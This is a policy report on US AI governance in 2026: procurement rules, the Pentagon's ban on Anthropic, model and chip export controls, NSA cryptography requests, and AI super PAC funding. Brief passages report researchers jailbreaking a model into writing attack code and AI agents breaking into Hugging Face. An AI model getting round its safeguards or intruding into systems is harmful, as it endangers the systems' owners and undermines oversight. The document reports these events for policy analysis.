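| Talks with China | Nothing binding so far | President | Nobody, unless they produce a treaty | Loss of control and military use |

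### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, the day he released the AI Action Plan. The order applies to the large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking," which means they give accurate answers and admit uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, which means developers don't deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers. Trump gave diversity, equity and inclusion as his main example of a dogma to keep out.

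Agencies enforce this through their contracts. If a company breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the company for removing the model. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to ask sellers for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how they built and tested the model, so sellers comply largely by disclosing information.

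A government is entitled to decide what it buys, and Trump wrote in the order that Washington should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But federal purchasing terms could also affect the models the public gets, as R Street complains California's rules do. The effect is probably small here, because a developer can give federal customers a version with different instructions. The order has almost no bearing on frontier safety, since a perfectly neutral model could still help someone break into a power grid.

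### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "all lawful use." On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic rejected those terms, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

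Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March. His department then ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defense work. Thubron notes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive such a label, which the government more often applies to foreign adversaries.

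The Pentagon relied on two statutes with different wording, losing under one and winning under the other. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation under that section because Anthropic had enforced its contract terms in good faith. The broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in ETV Bharat's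 *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon has a good argument about reliability. Commanders can't plan around a tool if its maker might change what it will do, and in a democracy the elected government should decide which lawful operations to carry out. However, the Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, which Anthropic told the court would have done less damage to its reputation. The majority thought a termination for the same stated reasons would have been just as stigmatizing, and noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. But the ban also stopped every other defense contractor from using Claude in its military work, which an ordinary termination would not have done.

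Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, an ability the government could treat as a risk of losing access. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, also criticizes the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors.

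The ruling could also matter for frontier safety, because developers prevent misuse largely by training models to refuse. A refusal to help design a pathogen is also a restriction set by the developer. The Pentagon has no obvious reason to object to it, but the majority's reading of "manipulate" doesn't distinguish it from the restrictions Hegseth objected to.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive. ETV Bharat reports that the California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court saw the matter as a contract dispute, and pointed out that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic throughout the company's years of public advocacy on AI safety.

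The ban remained in force after the September ruling, and Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. The ban applies to the Defense Department and its contractors' work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use Claude. Contractors have to work out whether it covers software such as an accounting program that runs on Claude and supports a defense contract only indirectly, and some may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

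Defense One (2026) reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was nevertheless using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model under special exceptions in August. The exceptions may be justified, but they are awkward for Hegseth, who had formally found that no measure less intrusive than removal was reasonably available.

### Export controls on models

In March, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restricting military customers too tightly. The Commerce Department acted in June because it thought Fable 5's safeguards against hackers were too loose. These positions don't strictly contradict each other because they concern different users, but no published rule set out how Anthropic could satisfy both departments.

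Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led to the June controls and used it to make Fable 5 look for software flaws and write attack code, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

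The legal basis was weak. Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies and on rules meant to keep products from foreign military intelligence services. But as Mondaq explains, it had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

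A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. That was probably the best available argument, because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the judicial review that federal agencies ordinarily face. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

In return, Anthropic tightened its filters, which also blocked more harmless requests, and offered the government more early access to its models. The episode produced a real safety measure within three weeks, much faster than a normal regulation. It also hurt the government's own defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5.

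### Chips for China

The administration has been more willing to let China buy chips. American companies need a license to sell advanced AI chips there, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. The deal excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take business away from the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

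By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these figures from licensing records that the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore don't measure how much computing power China gained.

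It was willing to allow a lot of chips, including 150,000 for Tencent. An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. If all of Tencent's chips were H200s and ran at 40% of that speed, together they would perform 6 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state frontier laws, in about 19 days. Tencent and Alibaba, which had approval for 75,000 chips, are now both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

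Chinese developers can also rent chips that they aren't allowed to buy. A data center in Southeast Asia could import restricted chips legally and sell time on them to a company in Beijing. Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November to address this loophole. The rule may be stronger in court if it attaches conditions to the license for the physical chip, which Commerce has long had the power to do. If it treats the rental itself as an export, it will face the same objection as the June order on Anthropic's models.

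Enforcement of the export controls has itself become a scandal. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, according to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarize. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November.

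The Trump administration has used export licenses to control which Nvidia chips China can buy. In April 2025 it restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government receiving 25%.

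Members of both parties now want to write chip limits into the annual defense policy bill. One proposal, the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding restrictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress may act before the new members arrive in January. If the defense bill includes the limits, Trump would have to veto the whole bill to keep his discretion over chips.

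Export controls on chips address the fear that a hostile state will use frontier AI for cyberattacks or weapons. They don't make any American model safer, and a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous no matter which country it runs in.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In the fall of 2026, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. It wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The companies' models had been making faster progress in this field than expected.

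In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

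They announced no pause, and reports differ on whether there was one. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) says the statement appears to confirm that testing continues. But Faisal's *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026) says Reuters reported a day later that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November, and that OpenAI had paused too. The accounts could both be true, because a company can test what a new model can do before releasing it while halting research meant to find new attacks.

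The NSA has strong reasons for caution. Nobody can patch the world's encryption quickly, and a stolen method would work against every system that had not yet switched. Foreign intelligence services are also collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later, as the NSA warned in the advisory covered by CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The companies reply that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that a pause in American labs won't stop others from making the same discoveries. As a partial concession to the agency, they have restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret.

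Courts have nothing to review when the government only makes a request, since companies can in theory say no. The NSA has tried seeking voluntary cooperation before. In 1981, an academic panel formed after disputes with the agency recommended that researchers voluntarily send it their cryptography papers before publication. The agency is now considering firmer measures, including security clearances for AI researchers who do sensitive code-breaking work and a first look at their significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

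If they were, the government could expect a free speech challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the question is still open.

### Talks with China and the Paris Call

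After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel may be the most useful part. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank the way OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had told Washington what happened.

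Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, the Biden White House said in a written statement that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

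If Bessent's version is right and Trump did promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, he promised China something close to one of the two limits that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. Trump could fairly answer that a commitment between governments is different from a supplier's veto, but that would suggest the Pentagon objected more to who set the limit than to the limit itself.

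The United States and China, which build most frontier models, did not join France, Canada and the other countries that signed the Paris Call in November. Their absence has little practical effect because the Paris Call sets no common risk limits. The Trump administration had also declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that September that the United States rejects global governance of AI. A bilateral channel with China fits that view because Washington gives up no authority to an international body.

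### Is this light regulation?

The administration responds that buying decisions and national security measures are different from regulating an industry. Order 14319 explicitly distinguishes federal purchasing from the private market. On cryptography, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton described the arrangement as "cooperation among these companies and the federal government." The argument has some merit. A targeted measure spares the many developers that pose no special risk, and officials can drop it within weeks, whereas regulations tend to outlive the problem that prompted them.

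The answer is convincing for Order 14319 and for chips, where the government is acting as a customer or using an established power over trade with a rival. It is much less convincing for the models themselves. When Commerce lifted the June controls, Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5," wording that would suit a licensing agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's reviews to a secret regulatory regime, though VandeHei approves of the agency's caution on encryption. He doesn't name the models or his sources, but the June restrictions on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 make the claim plausible.

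The administration has kept written rules light but holds substantial power over the companies, and its discretion in using that power makes it hard to rule out favoritism. Huang had cultivated a close relationship with Trump before winning the H200 decision, while Anthropic, which funds groups that campaign for AI regulation, lost its Pentagon business. The appeals court found no retaliation, and the H200 decision has a policy rationale, but published criteria would have made both decisions easier to defend.

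Companies can also lose more from these controls than from the state laws that the White House calls onerous, which cap fines at $3 million for a repeat violation. Anthropic lost a $200 million contract and, for almost three weeks, its two best models, although no one had shown that it broke a law.

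## The AI super PACs, their donors and their structure

Two rival networks with the same basic structure account for most AI-related spending on the 2026 federal elections. Leading the Future wants one national rulebook in place of state AI laws, and Public First wants stricter rules for AI developers.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Former representatives Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican |
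| Central super PAC | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Committee for Democratic races | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republican races | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The nonprofits can also pay for political advertising, but they don't have to name their donors.

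Leading the Future's known donors give mostly to its central super PAC, which divides the money among the network's other committees. Public First's donors give mostly to its nonprofit, which funds its super PACs. The public therefore knows much more about who paid for Leading the Future's election ads than about who paid for Public First's, although Public First campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

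### The crypto model

Leading the Future copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake and its affiliates put $133 million into congressional races in 2024 and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where they spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They spent $40 million of that helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee and was skeptical of crypto. Vlasto also does communications work for Fairshake, and Leading the Future's biggest donors, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave Fairshake $23.8 million in 2025.

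A network like this can influence members of Congress whose races it never enters, because members who have seen a colleague lose may fear being next. This works only if the network is widely known to have a lot of money, which is one reason to announce large sums early. Having a committee for each party gives the network allies whichever party wins. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model."

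AI's critics have financial backing that crypto's critics lacked, because some of the people who build AI want more regulation and are willing to fund the campaign for it.

### Who funds Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported the launch in August 2025 and put the new network's funding at $100 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for 2025, lists $50.1 million in contributions:

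- $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the founders' venture capital firm, on 22 August
- $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, on 12 September
- $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity

Leading the Future's next quarterly filing shows that Andreessen Horowitz gave another $25 million on 11 February 2026, bringing contributions to $75.1 million. The filings list each of the firm's gifts twice, once under the firm and once under its two founders at $12.5 million apiece, so adding the founders' money to the firm's counts the same gift twice.

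The Brockmans gave as individuals. OpenAI appears in these filings only as Greg Brockman's employer, though *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, lists the company among those "funneling" money into the races. OpenAI may have had some involvement, since its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, held talks with Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs before the launch, according to a Wikipedia summary reprinted in The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*.

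In June 2026, Leading the Future helped defeat Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary. Brockman then backed out of giving a further $25 million amid heavy pushback from OpenAI staff, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. In mid-October the network also lost its only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, who had given $500,000 to Think Big a year earlier. A spokesperson said he would not donate again.

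The network was already raising little by then. It had $51.1 million at the end of March, sent $10 million to each of its two party committees that spring, and ended June with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Unless it had other large expenses, it therefore raised well under $1 million in those three months. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the group had the resources to keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions."

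Leading the Future has claimed much larger sums than its filings show. Fox News reported that the super PAC said it raised more than $125 million in 2025 and began 2026 with more than $70 million on hand. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found that the super PAC and its affiliates had reported raising $50.8 million and had $49.6 million left.

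Pledges could explain about two thirds of the difference in fundraising, if the network counted the firm's second $25 million and the Brockmans' planned second $25 million. They can't explain the difference in cash, because the network would not yet have received the money. The other $20 million was presumably held by Build American AI or state committees, which don't file these reports with the FEC.

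Some donors may also have given to those parts of the network. NOTUS reports that Leading the Future named Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale as a donor, and Common Dreams also names Palantir's CEO, Alex Karp, as one. Neither man appears in the main super PAC's first two filings.

The network has also added committees. It gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level group, in March 2026. A fourth federal super PAC, Building the Future, backs supporters of data centers and began advertising in mid-October. It spent $2.5 million on Darline Graham, the Republican nominee for the Senate in South Carolina. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows no receipts for the PAC through the end of September. The last regular FEC reports before the election covered money received up to 14 October, so a donor who gave after that could pay for ads in the final weeks and stay anonymous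 until after the vote.

### Public First and Anthropic

Carson and Stewart founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future, which Carson called "the forcing function." They originally hoped to raise $50 million, but by 30 June 2026 Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Bores lost his primary during those ten days, and the organizers attributed the fundraising to a backlash against the industry's attacks on candidates who favor regulation.

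Anthropic is the best-known donor to the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million on 12 February, citing the dangers of people misusing AI and of models acting outside their users' control. It announced a second $20 million on 21 July. Anthropic (2026) described both gifts as support for public education and policy work, and said that the nonprofit can't use them to influence the election of any candidate.

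Scripps News says half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, but it counts both of the company's gifts, and the $80 million total predates the second, made in July. Anthropic's share was about a quarter at the end of June and would be about 40% with the July gift, if nobody else gave in between. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that the nonprofit's other backers are not public, so the source of roughly $60 million is unknown.

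Anthropic's condition bars Public First Action from spending the company's money on ads that ask people to vote for someone. NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* explains that the group can still spend it on lobbying and on issue ads, which discuss a political topic without asking for a vote.

But the gifts probably help Public First's election work indirectly. If Anthropic pays for the lobbying and the issue ads, the nonprofit can use more of its other donors' money on elections. Tax law also bars a nonprofit of this kind from making elections its primary activity, so the more it spends on education and policy, the more it can spend on candidates. Outsiders can't check that Public First Action keeps the money separate, since it doesn't publish how it spends each gift.

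Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. His donation is separate from the company's $40 million and can pay for election advertising. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that five other Anthropic employees gave a total of nearly $2.2 million in June. The super PAC also received $250,000 from a Google DeepMind engineer and $5,000 from an OpenAI employee. About 92% of its receipts that quarter came from Anthropic employees.

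Anthropic staff had also given $168,500 to Bores's campaign by February, the Los Angeles Times reports, and an Anthropic researcher was the only 2025 donor to Dream NYC, a small super PAC that backed him.

The contest is partly between two groups of AI companies and investors, and both networks have donors with a commercial interest in the outcome. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI and many AI start-ups, which could grow faster under lighter rules. Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic wants policies that would favor its own business. These donors may well also believe what they say about regulation, and their employees' personal gifts are hard to explain by profit alone.

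### From a donor to an advertisement

One path of money through Leading the Future's network is easy to trace. Greg Brockman gave the central super PAC $12.5 million in September 2025. On 24 February 2026, it sent $5 million to Think Big, which buys its advertising through Lantern Production Consultants. In a single filing in early June, Think Big reported spending $2.1 million on television, mail and digital ads against Bores. Every contributor to the central super PAC's account was on the public record by then, but nobody can say whether Brockman's money or Andreessen Horowitz's paid for a particular ad, because it sat in the same account.

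Money also moves through the nonprofit Build American AI. Leading the Future gave it $500,000 on 9 October 2025, and the FEC filing records only that payment. People can give to Build American AI directly, and their names may never become public. In May 2026, Leading the Future endorsed 16 Republican state legislators and supported them with "paid awareness campaigns" through the nonprofit. The amounts spent are not public because the campaigns ran as issue ads.

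Amodei's $1 million donation to Public First is unusually easy to trace. The group had about $446,000 at the start of April and received almost nothing else before 8 June. By 3 June it had transferred $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, at least $854,000 of which must have been Amodei's. A week later, Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported spending about $422,000 on television and digital advertising for Bores, bought through the firm Bryson Gillette. Amodei's money may have paid for some of these ads, but the PAC also had other funds.

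Most of those funds came from the nonprofit Public First Action. Jobs and Democracy raised $20.7 million by 30 September, including about $15.4 million from the nonprofit, according to Transformer. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows that the Republican committee got nearly all of its $8.4 million from the same source. The FEC reports accurately name Public First Action as the donor, but they don't show voters who gave the nonprofit that money.

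Public First Action has also paid for advertising by groups outside its network. It gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC backed by the technology investors Garry Tan and Chris Larsen, which was opposing Saikat Chakrabarti in a San Francisco congressional race. A review of only Public First's own super PACs would have missed this donation.

### Pledged, raised and spent

Published totals for these groups vary widely because they measure different things.

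| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own fundraising claim | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by 30 June 2026 |
| Raised by its federal super PACs, without transfers between them | About $76 million | About $30 million |
| Share of that from named people and companies | Nearly all | About a fifth |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37 million | $26 million |
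| Total midterm spending, according to Bloomberg | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future described the $140 million for itself and its affiliates as "raised to date." Bloomberg later described the money as committed, which fits the filings better. Public First's claim covers the nonprofit and includes money it can't spend on elections, such as Anthropic's.

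Fundraising totals can also count transfers between committees twice. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* gives the network's combined fundraising as $80.8 million, but the donations it lists add up to about $76 million. The extra $5 million looks like a transfer from the central super PAC to Think Big that the total counts twice. A committee can also appear to have spent more than it raised, because super PACs have to report large independent expenditures within a day or two but their donors much less often, as Citation Needed points out in its overview of AI and crypto money.

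Bloomberg's $63 million figure for Public First came from the group itself. Its two party committees reported only about $26 million of independent expenditures by 1 December. The other $37 million or so isn't itemized in federal candidate filings and could have gone to issue ads, grants to other groups and state races. Leading the Future has a similar gap of about $17 million. Independent expenditures are the better basis for comparing the two networks' election advertising, because each is reported with a candidate, an amount and a vendor.

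### Meta and the smaller groups

Meta has concentrated on state politics, using company money. It announced $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for a super PAC in California. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* described both as dormant in late June. By then, Meta's committees Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois had spent about $1.9 million. They report to state agencies, so totals based on FEC data leave them out.

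Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) give to federal candidates of both parties through ordinary corporate PACs. Unlike super PACs, these can give directly to campaigns, but the law limits how much. Nvidia doesn't have a PAC.

Trump's allies have a separate nonprofit, Innovation Council Action, which supports the White House's deregulatory AI agenda. It pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms, according to The Nation, and would probably form a super PAC to do so. The $100 million is a plan rather than a record of money raised or spent, though it often appears beside the other networks' totals. As a nonprofit, the group can keep its donors' names private.

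Guardrails Alliance publishes a tracker that follows Leading the Future's money from its donors through its committees to individual races. The tracker doesn't cover the alliance's own funding.

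## What the super PACs want and what their advertisements say

Leading the Future and Public First both say they want federal rules for AI, but they disagree about how strict those rules should be and what should happen to state laws in the meantime. Voters hear little of this because the ads the two networks run for candidates often don't mention AI.

### What each group asks for

Leading the Future started with a broad goal and few specifics. Its launch announcement promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda" to keep the United States ahead in AI (Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership*, 2025). The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" (Reuters, *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs*, 2026). Its co-leader, Josh Vlasto, wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" (CNBC, *What AI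 companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). The White House asked Congress for something similar in its March 2026 framework.

The table sets out the groups' positions on the main controls. "None found" doesn't mean that a group has no view.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | US leadership in AI | AI safety, transparency and oversight | More regulation of AI | State candidates who favor the tech industry |
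| Preemption | Wants one national framework, but has endorsed New York's law | Against, unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | None found | None found, though Meta objects to a patchwork of state laws |
| Published safety frameworks | Accepts New York's rule | Wants transparency from frontier developers | None found | None found |
| Incident reports | Accepts New York's rule | None found | None found | None found |
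| Outside audits | Its nonprofit supports them with conditions | None found | None found | None found |
| Testing before release | None found | Wants some government role | None found | None found |
| Power to halt a model | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Liability | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Chip exports | None found | Wants export controls | None found | None found |

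Leading the Future accepted New York's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports when it endorsed the final RAISE Act in 2026. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, said in a post quoted by Gizmodo that outside audits of frontier models "will be important, if implemented properly and professionally." The nonprofit worried that bureaucracies without enough AI expertise would make the audits political or useless.

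Anthropic gave the clearest list of Public First's priorities when it announced its first donation to the group in February. It said the group would work with politicians who want transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Brad Carson, who co-founded the group, told CNBC that companies can't release powerful models "into the wild with no government concern." He also said that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The two networks could therefore support the same bill if they agreed on how much it should require of developers.

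Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that launched in June 2026 with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). It wants AI regulation and presents itself mainly as a counterweight to Leading the Future.

Meta created its American Technology Excellence Project to fight state bills it considers onerous (Axios, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, 2025). The company told CIO Dive that more than 1,100 AI bills introduced in 2025 were adding to a patchwork that could hold the technology back. On its site, Meta says its four state-level committees support candidates "aligned with Meta's policy priorities." If Meta helps elect enough friendly state legislators, it will face fewer strict state laws whether or not Congress preempts them.

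### What the donors want

OpenAI, whose president helped fund Leading the Future, and Anthropic have published much more detailed positions than the groups have.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | For frontier safety laws, once a comprehensive federal framework exists | Only if federal rules at least match its own proposals, and then narrowly |
| Published safety frameworks | Supports the state laws that require them | Required, with yearly certification that the company complies |
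| Incident reports | Required, plus notice to organizations that a model breaks into | Required within 15 days |
| Outside audits | Required, preferably by federal law | Required, with a published opinion on the risk |
| Testing before release | CAISI must evaluate the most capable models | Developers must test for four kinds of risk and publish the results |
| Power to halt a model | Opposed in June; wants shared rules on when to stop since September | Government should be able to block dangerous models |
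| Liability | Dropped its support for a liability shield in Illinois | No immunity for obeying federal rules |
| Chip exports | None found | Tighter controls on chips and the equipment that makes them |

OpenAI's entries come mainly from two statements. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supported the three state frontier laws and a federal framework that would eventually replace such laws. Three months later, its policy chief called for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules and said states should keep legislating until Congress acts (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He also endorsed four more California bills. OpenAI had previously lobbied against some of them, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning*.

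The companies differ most on whether the government should be able to stop a release. CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI wanted compulsory evaluations but didn't want regulators to decide whether a company may deploy a model. By September, Lehane wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but he didn't propose giving any agency the power to enforce them.

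Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) describes how such a power might work. An agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these as options and suggests ways to limit abuse, such as requiring the agency to go to court and barring it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

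Suppose an outside evaluator found that a new model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, even with its safeguards on. Anthropic's proposal would let the agency ask a judge to keep the model off the market, while OpenAI's June position would still leave the release decision to the developer.

The evaluators in Anthropic's proposal would also do more than the Illinois auditors, because they would say publicly whether they agreed with the company's estimate of the danger. Neither company's proposal is stricter on every kind of incident, though. Anthropic's would require a report whenever someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt, but would count a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI's rule on notifying victims would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which Anthropic's definition might miss.

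### Where donors and their groups diverge

OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that no outside political group speaks for the company and that Brockman's support for Leading the Future is personal. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told a reporter in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say," according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future's spokesman replied that neither the super PACs nor the nonprofit had ever received money from OpenAI. The super PACs' public filings support his claim about them, but Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors.

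By the fall, OpenAI and Leading the Future were taking different positions on AI regulation. While Lehane was asking Congress for binding rules, the super PAC network was funding Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Amanda McKinney in Washington state, two Republicans who oppose "heavy-handed" AI regulation, according to Reuters. In October, Sam Altman narrowed the difference slightly by describing OpenAI's approach as a "lighter-touch regulatory stance" and saying there was "a lot of daylight" between his company and Anthropic (The Business Times' *‘Should accept some bad things happening’*).

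Andreessen Horowitz has long argued against state AI laws, a position closer to what Leading the Future originally wanted. Another group it backs, the American Innovators Network, opposed New York's RAISE Act, which Leading the Future later endorsed, and Illinois's SB 315, which Build American AI later endorsed. Leading the Future's network now speaks more warmly of state laws that OpenAI supports but still funds candidates who oppose strict rules. Transformer suggests that it does this under pressure to please both the OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz camps.

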